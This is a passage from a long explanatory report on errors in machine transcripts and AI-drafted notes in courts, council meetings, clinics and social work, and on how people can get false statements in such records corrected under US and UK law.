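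Human reporters also make mistakes. In *Testifying while Black* (2019), the linguist Taylor Jones, the sociologist Jessica Kalbfeld and colleagues had 27 court reporters in Philadelphia transcribe recorded sentences of African American English. On average, the reporters got 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the full sentences right. They heard isolated sentences and could not ask anyone to repeat them, so they might do better in a courtroom.

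When the Irish Courts Service tested its system, it found 585 errors in more than 30,000 manually checked words, TheStory.ie reports. The service gave the error rate as 2.2%, although 585 errors in 30,000 words is slightly under 2%. Both figures are better than the 95% accuracy that NCRA's basic professional certificate requires on dictated passages at up to 225 words a minute, but the comparison is misleading because a working reporter goes on to correct the draft. At a 2% error rate, five hours of continuous speech at 150 words a minute would contain about 900 errors, and somebody would have to find the ones that matter before certifying the transcript.

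### Justice Transcribe

In England and Wales, the main argument for machine transcripts is cost. Victims have paid hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds for a Crown Court transcript, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, which announced the accuracy study of the Justice Transcribe software on 14 April 2026. The software would have to meet "required accuracy standards" while costing less and working faster. The announcement does not give the maximum error rate allowed.

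New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026) traces the study to a recommendation by Sir Brian Leveson, who reviewed the criminal courts for the government. The solicitor Katie Wheatley told the journal she expected the research to examine how to verify accuracy and protect recordings of closed hearings. Brett Dixon of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wanted courts to keep the audio so people could check the text against it. The Victims' Commissioner, Claire Waxman, welcomed the project because transcripts help victims understand what happened at a hearing and process it in their own time.

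The legal status of these transcripts is still undecided. An MP asked whether AI transcripts would have the same evidential status as human ones in appeals and judicial reviews. The courts minister, Sackman (2026), replied on 23 January in *Criminal Proceedings* that any wider use would need human review and a definition of that status. In a separate answer, she accepted that criminal cases would need safeguards to identify and correct errors, according to Solicitor News' *AI-Generated Transcripts Piloted in Criminal Proceedings as Government Acknowledges Error Risks*.

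Human review will limit the software's savings. If a reviewer must listen to the whole hearing, the ministry saves only the cost of typing. The ministry could skip the review for a copy that helps a victim understand the case and require it for a copy that goes to the Court of Appeal. The two copies would need different labels, because a victim might later want to quote hers in a complaint or a civil claim.

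The ministry has little time to decide. In 2023 it set up a four-year, £20 million framework with eight transcription suppliers, according to Digital Watch's *MoJ explores AI for criminal court transcripts*. The Law Gazette understands that the commercial contracts are due for renewal in 2027. From spring 2027, victims in Crown Court cases will also be able to request free transcripts of the judge's sentencing remarks. The Gazette says nobody has decided who else would get free machine transcripts.

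Evidence from the ministry's other uses of the tool is mostly about time. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* says that the immigration tribunal pilot reduced manual note-taking and sped up the preparation of decisions, but gives no error rate. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, a case study of the tool in probation, estimates that it could save 450,000 staff hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News. That figure does not show whether the tool can produce an accurate record of a contested trial. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports that a Cambridge academic found the same gap across the justice system, where officials measure whether AI makes their work more efficient but not whether it helps people with their legal problems.

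### A proposed US task force

Two companion bills before the US Congress would have a task force study speech recognition in state and federal courts. Senator Roger Wicker's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give a 15-member task force 18 months to report on accuracy, costs, security and whether software alters the words of people with accents, dialects or speech impediments. The *Oversight of AI in Courts Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), proposed in March, covers much the same questions.

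Four members of the task force would work for the federal government. The other 11 would include a civil liberties specialist, a judge who has reversed a ruling because of a faulty record, and a member of a professional association that specialises in court records. These outside members could not work for AI companies or take money from them. This would protect the task force from vendors' influence, but the bill has no matching rule for court reporters, whose jobs are at stake.

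The bill defines automatic speech recognition as technology that works "without using artificial intelligence", and puts AI-based recognition in a separate category. Engineers use the term for both, and almost every current recogniser relies on machine learning. The task force would study both categories, so the mistake may do little harm, but a court that copied the definition into its rules could exempt the software it meant to regulate.

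The task force would only make recommendations. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### When a meeting transcript is a public record

Outside the courts, a machine transcript usually has no certificate, and officials may not know whether it is a record or a rough draft. US federal regulations on working files give a fairly clear test. An agency must treat drafts or rough notes as records if someone made them available to other employees for official purposes, such as comment or follow-up, and they contain unique information that helps explain the agency's decisions or actions.

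An official who uses a transcript only to write the minutes can therefore probably treat it as disposable. The official can't do that if the transcript goes to six colleagues and contains the only explanation of why the agency rejected a bid. Some meeting software emails the transcript to everyone invited, which may meet the first condition before anyone has read it. Retention schedules then determine how long the agency keeps the file.

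A transcript labelled as a draft can still be subject to freedom-of-information law. For example, the clerk of an English council committee might leave a meeting's machine transcript in a shared folder after writing the minutes. If a resident requests it under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, the council must consider releasing it, because the Act covers recorded information that a public body holds. The council cannot refuse merely because the transcript is inaccurate, though it can send a note explaining the errors. An exemption may apply, for example to protect personal data. Deleting the transcript after the request to prevent its release would be a crime.

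US federal agencies have somewhat more room to withhold drafts. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts internal discussions that come before a decision, if they are less than 25 years old and releasing them would cause foreseeable harm. Agencies must generally still release factual parts they can reasonably separate. The Act does not apply to the courts or Congress, which have their own rules on access.

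Transcript errors will matter for longer if governments keep more records. QOSHE's *Victims can't access their court transcripts because they're too expensive* (2026), a repost of an article from The Conversation, reports that the UK government has abandoned its policy of destroying court records. Historians will benefit, but they will also need to know which transcripts someone has checked.

### Parliamentary reporters and oral historians

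Parliamentary reporters have edited speech for much longer than software has. Hansard, the official report of the UK Parliament, follows a 1907 definition under which reporters remove repetition and correct obvious mistakes but leave out "nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech". Readers therefore know that the transcript has been edited and what rules the reporters followed.

Hansard also treats a reporter's mistake differently from a speaker's. If a minister says 40 hospitals and the reporter writes 14, the reporter corrects the text. If the minister says 40 when the true number is 14, 40 should stay in the text. Hansard publishes the minister's correction separately and links it to the original words. An archive that used AI to fix speakers' factual mistakes in a transcript would erase the evidence that the minister had misled anyone.

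The US Congressional Record uses a bullet or a different typeface to mark statements that members inserted but never delivered. Transcription software could mark low-confidence words in a similar way, although many errors would still go unmarked.

Oral historians once cared much less about recordings. Columbia University's pioneering programme, which began in 1948, treated the transcript as the main document, partly because the interviewee had corrected it, and reused many of its early tapes after typing up the interviews. Most oral historians now treat the recording as the primary source and the transcript as a guide to it. Alessandro Portelli, an Italian oral historian, argued that a transcript turns something people hear into something they see, which always involves interpretation.

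Oral historians' working methods suit machine transcripts well. Baylor University's oral history institute has someone compare each draft with the recording, then sends it to the interviewee for review. The interviewee can catch a misheard family name that nobody else would know, but may also want to soften an embarrassing remark. An archive can accept both kinds of change if it marks any softened remark as the interviewee's revision and keeps the recording unchanged.

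### Labelling and correcting a machine transcript

A label should tell a stranger what the transcript is and how far anyone has checked it. For the harbour committee, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Machine transcript, partly checked. The approved minutes are the official record. |
| Meeting | Harbour committee, 3 March 2026 |
| Source audio | File name, length, checksum and planned deletion date |
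| Software | Product, model version, date of use and any list of expected words |
| Speaker labels | Grouped by software, named by the clerk from the attendance list |
| Checking | Clerk listened to the first 41 minutes on 5 March. Nobody has checked the rest. |
| Version | 2. Version 1 is the unedited machine output. |

The label's entry on checking matters most. "Reviewed by staff" could mean that someone listened to every word or that someone scrolled to the end and clicked a button. The label should also identify the official text, so that nobody quotes the machine's version of a vote when the minutes have the correct one.

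People copy individual pages and paragraphs, so a cover page alone is not enough. A short footer such as "machine transcript, not certified" can appear on each printed page. The same details should be in the file's metadata, where software can read them. The task force in the Senate bill would consider whether court records need permanent labels and metadata of this kind, including the software version and the changes it made.

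The transcript should also link to the audio. The Oral History Metadata Synchronizer, free software from the University of Kentucky, connects a transcript to its recording at one-minute intervals, so a reader can jump to roughly the right place. The link will break if the archive moves or deletes the audio, so the label should also give the time in the recording and the file's checksum.

VIDIZMO, which sells evidence-management software, recommends that courts keep the unedited machine transcript, the reviewer's name, the time of the review and every change for as long as they keep the record itself. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice is sound because comparing the machine's version with the certified one can show whether the reviewer checked the transcript. If a six-hour transcript of a noisy hearing has no changes, the reviewer may have signed it without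 checking it.

US deposition practice has an older method for correcting a transcript without erasing it. Under Rule 30(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a witness who asks in time gets 30 days to review the transcript and list any changes, with reasons. The court reporter attaches the list and leaves the original answers in place, so a lawyer can ask at trial why an answer changed from "yes" to "no".

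The harbour committee's clerk could do much the same. Suppose version 1 attributes "We knew the wall was unsafe" to the harbour master, Ms Doyle, when a resident said it. The clerk changes the name in version 3 and adds a note: "27:14. Speaker changed from Ms Doyle to a member of the public after R. Patel compared the voices on the recording, 9 April 2026." A reader who quoted version 1 in March can now see that it named the wrong speaker.

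The council can keep the earlier text but publish only the corrected version, restricting the old one to staff, investigators and anyone else with a good reason to see it. If the old version stayed on the website, the false line could damage Ms Doyle's career, and a search engine might show it without the correction. Ms Doyle may also have a legal right to a correction or to limits on how the council uses the text.

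The council cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can put a notice at the old web address and notify known recipients of the transcript. It is less likely to reach AI developers who collect public text to train their models. The Law Gazette notes that free court transcripts would obviously interest these developers.

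## Clinical and social-work notes written by machine

A clinical note becomes the official account of an appointment when the clinician signs it, much as a court transcript becomes official when a reporter certifies it. Unlike the reporter, who vouches only for the words, the clinician also vouches for what the patient meant and what should happen next, often in the same sentence of the note.

US hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, must require whoever was responsible for the care to authenticate each entry in the record. Software can't do this, so even a note written by a language model legally has a human author.

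The audio and the raw transcript usually stay outside the record. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge, in one of the first US rulings on the question, decided that exam-room audio serves administrative purposes and is like handwritten notes. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a doctor's handwritten notes don't preserve the patient's own words. More such disputes may follow. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes a patient's legal fight for the AI recording of a telehealth visit.

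Suppose a patient, Mr Lund, tells his doctor, "I skipped the tablets the week we were away." The AI scribe writes, "Patient reports not taking his medication," and the doctor signs the note. The doctor now appears to vouch for an admission Mr Lund didn't make, and an insurer or another doctor has little reason to question it.

A US court might give the sentence extra weight. The federal hearsay rules make an exception for statements patients make to get a diagnosis or treatment, because patients have good reason to tell their doctors the truth. That reasoning fails if the software made up the statement. Courts usually admit the note itself as a business record, but the other side can object that the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy. Mr Lund's lawyer should therefore ask how much of the note the doctor wrote and how carefully the doctor checked the rest.

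### Errors in the drafts

Before Ontario's procurement agency approved 20 AI scribes for the province's health professionals, it gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 products invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, including six that missed such details in both.

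These figures count products that failed at least once, whether they made one error or ten, so they don't show how often a typical note is wrong. However, the test conditions favoured the vendors, who produced the notes on their own premises with nobody watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

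Accuracy was also worth only 20 of the 530 points available in the approval, compared with 159 for the vendor's presence in Ontario. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still reached the pass mark of 371.

Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026) that it was "not news" that AI scribes from 2024 hallucinated. He said newer systems were better and that every serious deployment is designed for a clinician to review the notes. He is right that the Ontario results are weak evidence about today's products, but later tests have also found errors.

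In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Mayo Clinic Proceedings: Digital Health, 2025), Anderson, Mohan and colleagues tested four commercial scribes and one free one between December 2024 and February 2025. They played recordings of 14 simulated appointments in a quiet room, with the scribe running on a phone about a foot away, and marked each note against a list of key facts. On average, the notes omitted or got wrong 26.3% of these facts. The free scribe's rate was 46.1%, and without it the average falls to about 21%.

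About three quarters of the errors were omissions. In the commercial products' notes, false statements affected 1% to 2% of the key facts. The false statements included made-up test results and comments about a patient's memory and whether a patient took their medication.

The most dangerous error misrepresented the doctor's plan. In a simulated case of pneumonia with sepsis, the doctor planned to admit the patient immediately and start a named antibiotic. The free scribe's note listed admission as something to consider, and antibiotics as something to start only if tests confirmed an infection. A nurse who relied on the note would have thought the doctor wanted to wait.

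Better speech recognition would prevent only some of these errors. One commercial scribe made about six transcript errors per appointment and two others made more than 20, yet all three got 22% to 23% of the key facts wrong in their notes. Most mistakes therefore seem to arise when the language model writes the note. Errors in drug names are an exception, because many of them started in the transcript.

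SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a summary error from Sebastian Fox and colleagues' test of three commercial scribes. In a mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace instead. The note recorded the thumb splint as applied. A perfect transcript would have contained both remarks, so a reader could have seen which treatment the clinician chose.

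Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) ran seven products on eight scripted consultations in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, and also found that omissions were the main problem. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a Canadian study, was more favourable and found that all six scribes it tested wrote good to excellent notes, though they still left things out. Conversations with several speakers affected the quality of the notes, which is a concern when a relative comes to the appointment.

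Real appointments may be harder to summarise than scripted ones. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe in their own clinics and assessed 356 of its draft notes. They found omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%, but considered most of the errors mild.

### What clinicians catch

All these figures describe drafts. There seems to be very little research on how many errors remain once a clinician has reviewed and signed an AI-generated note. Such research is difficult because hospitals delete the audio.

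Anderson and colleagues cite older research that found errors in 4.8% to 71% of dictated notes that doctors had signed, a range too wide to be a useful estimate. They also cite a simulation in which clinicians editing AI-drafted replies to patients often missed clinically relevant errors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents users of health and social care, found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong.

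Clinicians' own notes also contain errors, so the fairest test compares AI notes with theirs. The US veterans' health service compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, using recordings of standardised visits. RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, reports that the AI notes scored lower on all ten measures of quality, including accuracy. Clinicians who know they are in a study may write better notes than they would at the end of a long day, so the real gap could be smaller. The AI notes were also unedited, and a draft that a careful clinician has corrected might be better than either kind.

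### A false line in a child's file

Social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute differed widely in how thoroughly they checked machine-written notes. In the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said that some went through every line and saved no time, while others skimmed the note for about two minutes and then pasted it into the council's system. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law, contrasts this range with the principle that a social worker signs off every note.

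None of the interviewees told the researchers that errors had got into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' work. In Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, one interviewee describes a child's file that contained wrong names or an irrelevant passage about somebody's cat. Interviews can't show how common such errors are, and Bruff said that councils mostly measure the time saved.

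A social worker caught the false report of suicidal thoughts before it reached the council's system, and told the researchers that it "could have had implications further on down the road".

In an invented English case, Ms Reid's two-year-old son screams until dawn, and she tells her social worker, "I can't do another night like that." The social worker then signs an AI-generated note in which her remark appears as a report of suicidal thoughts.

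A manager reads the note and calls a meeting with the police and health services. Under section 47 of the Children Act 1989, the council must make enquiries if it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The line about suicide would probably not meet that test by itself, but it makes other concerns, such as two missed appointments, look more serious.

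The social worker then repeats the line in a report for a child protection conference, and the health visitor and the nursery copy it into their own files. A later reader finds it in four places and may assume that Ms Reid told four people.

If the council applies to take the boy into care, the line goes into the social worker's statement to the court. The court may ask a psychiatrist to assess Ms Reid, and the psychiatrist will normally read the papers before meeting her. When she denies having had suicidal thoughts, the psychiatrist may take the denial as a symptom or an attempt to hide one.

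At the final hearing, the council has to prove the facts it relies on. A judge who believes Ms Reid will disregard the line. But the court can make an interim care order much earlier, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the legal test for a care order is met. Her son could spend months in foster care before anyone asks the social worker whether she remembers the remark.

The social worker is accountable for the line. She signed the court statement to confirm she believed it was true, and her regulator, Social Work England, requires accurate records. The Ada Lovelace researchers warn that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors the software introduced. Parker argues that this leaves social workers managing risks they cannot easily assess. For example, a social worker can spot an invented suicide threat but may not notice that a tool consistently describes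 women's problems in milder terms than men's.

Professionals can reasonably be held responsible for the notes they sign, but a council strongly influences whether they can check those notes, because it buys the software, sets the caseload and decides how long to keep the audio. One manager in the study wanted to find out whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. The second visit would take time they could have spent checking the note from the first.

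The law firm Browne Jacobson raises a related concern about the institute's finding that some staff use AI uncritically to fill in parts of care plans. A tool meant to record evidence could then help shape the decision. In Ms Reid's case, the plan might include a suicide-risk assessment that nobody would otherwise have thought of, and that assessment would make the original line seem more credible.

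### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

In late November 2025, Jose Saucedo, a patient, sued the San Diego health system Sharp HealthCare in California state court. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports his claim that a clinic used the AI scribe Abridge to record his July appointment without his consent. He says he found out by reading his medical notes.

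The complaint also alleges that Abridge automatically added false statements to charts, saying that patients "were advised" of the recording and had "consented" (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). Saucedo wants damages, corrections to medical records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and have proposed a class action on the patients' behalf.

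These are allegations, and Sharp has said it cannot comment on pending litigation. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported as of early December 2026.

If the claim about the charts is true, the note of consent probably came from a stock phrase rather than a misheard conversation. That phrase would help the hospital, because California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, and a note that Saucedo consented would be evidence against his lawsuit. The audio might show whether anyone asked him, unless staff did so before they started recording. But the audio may no longer exist, because the complaint says the clinic told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion, and he sued roughly four months after the appointment.

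Patients have since brought similar lawsuits over the same product. They sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California on 8 April 2026 (TechTarget, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*). Another lawsuit is against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). These cases mainly concern recording without consent and what the vendor did with the audio.

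### What clinicians and social workers gain

The best evidence of benefits for doctors comes from a trial by Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA Health. They randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by about 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. Some measures of burnout improved with both. Both scribes continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies (Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*).

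Studies without a control group tend to show larger effects. *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, cites one such study of 263 clinicians, in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Some of that drop could reflect enthusiasm for a new tool or a quieter month.

In *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, Wong (2026) summarises another study, which found modest time savings but longer notes. Longer notes might include details that a tired doctor would have left out, but they also take longer to check and give every later reader more to read.

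Social workers report bigger gains. Before Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland adopted a scribe, its children and families staff worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week. Stephen Morgan, who runs the service, told the CELCIS webinar that a pilot in another team then saved staff up to nine hours a week on administration. This figure is provisional because the council has not yet repeated its original survey of staff time. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace interviews said they had halved their paperwork, while others saved only a few minutes.

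Many also said they could pay more attention to the person in front of them. This may matter more than the time saved, and it could make the records more accurate, because someone who listened closely is more likely to notice a false sentence in the draft.

### Rules on review

Professional bodies generally agree that the clinician must check the note. Ahpra, which regulates health professionals in Australia, says practitioners who use an AI scribe are responsible for checking the record's accuracy. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates. A scribe that only writes down the doctor's own diagnosis might fall outside that law.

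Few rules define a proper check. Under Ontario's guidelines, doctors were supposed to review each note, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that they did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so. The auditor recommended making this confirmation compulsory, and the procurement agency agreed to look into whether future contracts could require it. Confirmation would make it clearer who is responsible for a note, but it would not show how carefully they checked it.

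In England, the rules on the products themselves are unclear. According to the Ontario audit, NHS England told health organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk category. But Stanciuc reported in August 2026 that none of the 27 scribes in use was regulated as a medical device. Even registration would give patients little assurance, because manufacturers of most Class I devices declare for themselves that the devices meet the requirements.

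Social workers have even less guidance. Bruff told the webinar that some English and Scottish councils have banned these tools from statutory work, while others encourage staff to use them widely. Some police forces do not allow them in joint meetings about children. In the United States, the Moritz Center for Societal Impact (2026) surveyed 1,179 social workers and found that AI was quickly becoming routine, with little clear guidance on using it ethically.

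Dumfries and Galloway has one of the clearer policies. Staff must edit every note and take ownership of it before they copy it into the case system, and managers also check its quality. A manager who wasn't at the meeting can notice that a note sounds generic, but cannot tell whether the person said what it reports.

The public also seems to want someone to check the notes. Jed Meers of the University of York told the same webinar about an experiment in which English carers read one of three descriptions of a care assessment. In these, the social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. The carers rated the version that mentioned no check far lower on almost every measure of fairness. They were broadly content with the checked version, and on some measures preferred it to handwritten notes.

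Staff cannot replay a whole visit for every note. A more practical rule might require them to replay the relevant minute before keeping any sentence in which someone reports suicidal thoughts, abuse or drug use, stops taking medication, or gives consent. They would delete the sentence if they couldn't find the words in the recording. Most notes would contain few such sentences.

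## Getting a false statement in a record corrected

Mr Lund told his doctor that he had skipped his tablets during a week away, but the signed note reads, "Patient reports not taking his medication." He can challenge that sentence in the United States, the EU and the UK. He should start quickly, because the recording that could settle the matter may be deleted within days.

If an error could cause harm soon, the patient should phone the clinic before writing any letters. Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, describes a patient who had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. They decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A pharmacist could act on that note the same day, while a formal correction can take months.

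### The first letter

Mr Lund needs the exact wording, so he should ask for the full signed note, any earlier drafts and the history of edits. In the same letter, he should ask for the audio and the raw transcript, and ask the hospital to make sure that neither it nor the vendor deletes them. Giving the date and time of the appointment will help staff find the right file.

An American hospital may well refuse to hand over the recording. Majid Afshar, a doctor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says in the article reprinted by the Oman Observer that patients typically cannot get the audio or the transcript. Mr Lund can still ask the hospital to play the passage itself, which doesn't require it to release anything. If he is considering a legal claim, he should tell the hospital, which may then have a duty to preserve the file.

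In the EU and the UK, Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which can include a recording of their voice. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, published guidance on AI transcription on 20 April 2026, according to Inside Privacy. The AEPD's *AI Voice Transcription (II)* explains that an organisation cannot refuse access just because other people's data is mixed in, if it can adequately protect those people, for example by masking their voices.

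Next comes the correction request. The UK regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office, and the ICO's *Your right to get your data corrected* advises people to state what is wrong, explain how to correct it and provide any evidence they have. People can ask by phone, but a letter proves what they asked for and when. Mr Lund's request could be three sentences long:

"Your note of 1 July states that I reported not taking my medication. I said that I skipped my tablets for one week in June, while I was away. Please correct the sentence and tell everyone who has received the note."

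A request to correct one sentence is easier to grant than a general complaint about the doctor. Mr Lund should write down what he remembers of the conversation. If his wife was at the appointment, she should write her own account before they compare memories. His pharmacy records may show that he collected his tablets on time. That wouldn't prove what he said, but it would make it less likely that he told the doctor he had stopped taking them.

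### Health records in the United States

HIPAA gives patients a right to have their records amended, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020) sets out the procedure. The provider must act within 60 days of receiving the request. It can take one extension of up to 30 days if it explains the delay in writing and gives a date by which it will act. It may require patients to make the request in writing and give reasons, but only if it has told them so in advance.

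The provider may refuse for any of four reasons:

- It did not create the record. This does not apply if the patient has reasonable grounds to believe that whoever did is no longer available to amend it.
- The information is outside the designated record set.
- The patient has no right to inspect the information. Psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separately are one example.
- The record is accurate and complete.

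The second ground could block a request to correct a raw transcript, so Mr Lund should ask the hospital to correct the signed note, which is clearly in the set. If the hospital refuses, it will most likely rely on the fourth ground.

If the hospital agrees, it must identify the affected record and attach or link the amendment, but the rule does not require it to delete the old sentence. The hospital must also ask Mr Lund who needs the correction, and make reasonable efforts to inform those people and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it to his detriment.

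If the hospital refuses, it must give its reason in plain language. Mr Lund can then file a statement of disagreement, which the hospital may limit to a reasonable length. The hospital may write a rebuttal and must send him a copy if it does, but the rule gives him no right to reply. The hospital must link all of these documents to the disputed note.

Filing the statement is worthwhile even if the hospital never changes its mind, because whenever the hospital later discloses the disputed sentence, it must include the statement and the linked documents, or an accurate summary of them. If Mr Lund doesn't file a statement, the hospital has to include his original request and its refusal with the note only if he asks.

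He cannot sue under HIPAA itself, but he can complain to the hospital or to the US Department of Health and Human Services, normally within 180 days of learning of the problem. The department will probably be more helpful if the hospital ignored his request than if it considered the request properly and disagreed.

### How often requests succeed

*Patient-initiated electronic health record amendment requests* (Hanauer, Preib and colleagues, 2014) examined 818 requests that 181 patients made to the University of Michigan's health system between 2006 and 2012. Clinicians approved 406, just under half. They approved 58.6% of requests to add missing information, but only 27.8% of requests to remove information that was correct.

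These requests predate AI scribes, and the study gives no separate rate for disputes over what a patient said, though some did occur. One patient denied ever mentioning a loss of interest in work. In another case, a clinician offered to paste in the patient's comments but insisted that everything in the note came from her or from existing records.

Some of the refusals show why delay hurts. One clinician had "no recollection of this case from 5 years ago", and another could not verify a note because the physician assistant who saw the patient had left. Patients won 35 of the 36 requests about information they had seen on the hospital's new portal or in a summary of their visit. Reading the information promptly may have helped, but neither source contained the clinicians' full notes, so those errors may also have been easier to check.

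Very few people ask for a correction. The Michigan health system received about one amendment form for every 500 requests to see a chart. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* (Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund, 2026) cites a US study of 22,000 patients in which one in five reported finding an error, and patients considered 40% of those errors serious. The people who do ask may have stronger cases or be more determined than the rest, so an approval rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all disputed notes are wrong.

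Patients respond differently when a provider asks them to look for errors. In a pilot at Geisinger Health System in the United States, 89% of the patients who returned a form wanted changes to their medication list, the trade magazine For The Record reports. Pharmacists phoned patients and then accepted 67% of the requested updates. A medication list is easier for a pharmacist to check than a record of what someone said, but the pilot suggests that many patients know of errors in their records and don't report them until asked.

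### Rectification and restriction under the GDPR

Article 16 of the GDPR requires an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data without undue delay and to complete incomplete data. The organisation normally has one month to respond. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests, provided it explains the delay to the person within the first month.

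The Spanish guidance applies this to machine transcripts. If a transcript attributes to someone a statement that "does not correspond to what was actually said", AEPD considers that the organisation must correct it. The guidance interprets an article that applies across the EU and has a near-identical UK version, though it is not a court ruling and does not bind regulators elsewhere. In Canada, the law firm Torkin Manes reports that the Ontario privacy regulator's checklist for AI scribes calls for policies that let patients correct AI-generated records.

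Mr Lund can also restrict use of the sentence under Article 18 while the organisation checks it. The organisation may store restricted data but cannot use it without his consent, except for purposes such as legal claims or protecting another person's rights. Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Right of rectification policy and procedure* treats restriction during a check as good practice. In a medical file, he should ask to restrict only the disputed words, since his doctors still need the rest of the note.

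If the organisation decides that the disputed data is accurate, it must tell the person why and explain that they can complain to the regulator or go to court. The ICO also recommends adding a note to the system recording that the person disputes the data, and why.

Since 19 June 2026, UK organisations have had to give people a clear way to make data protection complaints. They must acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, investigate it and tell the person the outcome (ICO, *New data protection complaints law now in force*, 2026). Mr Lund should complain to the organisation before going to the regulator.

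The regulator will not investigate every complaint in depth. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the factors it considers include whether the problem causes serious harm, affects vulnerable people or involves data that people have no practical choice about providing. That last factor fits medical and social-work records, so a complaint should mention it. The regulator will also look for a pattern if it receives twelve complaints about one organisation in a month, so several patients whose records contain false statements from the same scribe may get further if each of them complains.

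Computer Weekly reports that the ICO received nearly 40,000 complaints in 2025 and issued only a few fines. Campaigners argue that organisations therefore have little to fear. But fines are a poor measure of how often people get their records corrected, because a surgery may correct a note as soon as the regulator writes to it.

### Police, social-work and employment files

UK police have separate rules for data they use in law enforcement. Sections 46 to 48 of the Data Protection Act 2018, under the heading *Data subject's rights to rectification or erasure etc* (2018), require a force to correct inaccurate data or, if it must keep the data as evidence, to restrict the data's use instead.

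This means Mr Dunne, whose alibi was lost when his burglary interview was transcribed, probably couldn't make the police rewrite a transcript they needed for his trial. In the ICO's example, a force may refuse a request to change a witness statement if the change would obstruct an investigation. Mr Dunne's solicitor should challenge the transcript in the criminal case.

A force may also keep an accurate record of an unfounded allegation. If a neighbour told police that Dunne had threatened her, the record that she said so is accurate even if he never did, but it is wrong if software invented her remark. Dunne was not there to hear what she said, so he should ask the force to check the recording of her.

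Police forces can also add a statement from the person concerned to the record. Cumbria Police call this a disputed information marker and offer to help people write it.

Americans have fewer rights over police files. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers only federal agencies, and state law governs most local police files and child-welfare records. The Act also lets federal agencies exempt many law-enforcement records from amendment. The FBI claimed such an exemption against a rejected job applicant in *Vymetalik v. FBI* (D.C. Cir. 1986).

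UK social-work files come under the ordinary GDPR rules, but correcting the council's file will not change a statement the council has already submitted to the court. Ms Reid, whose remark about a bad night became a report of suicidal thoughts, should tell her solicitor at once and deny in her own evidence that she said the words attributed to her. She should also ask the council to correct its file, because other professionals will use it long after the hearing.

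Employees in the UK and the EU can use the GDPR too. They should send their correction to everyone who received the transcript, before the disciplinary decision if they can. In the United States, HIPAA does not cover ordinary personnel files. Some states, including Michigan and Illinois, let employees attach a statement to a disputed record. Ms Ortiz should object in writing even if she has no such right, because her employer might later argue that her silence meant she agreed with the transcript.

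### If the professional believed it

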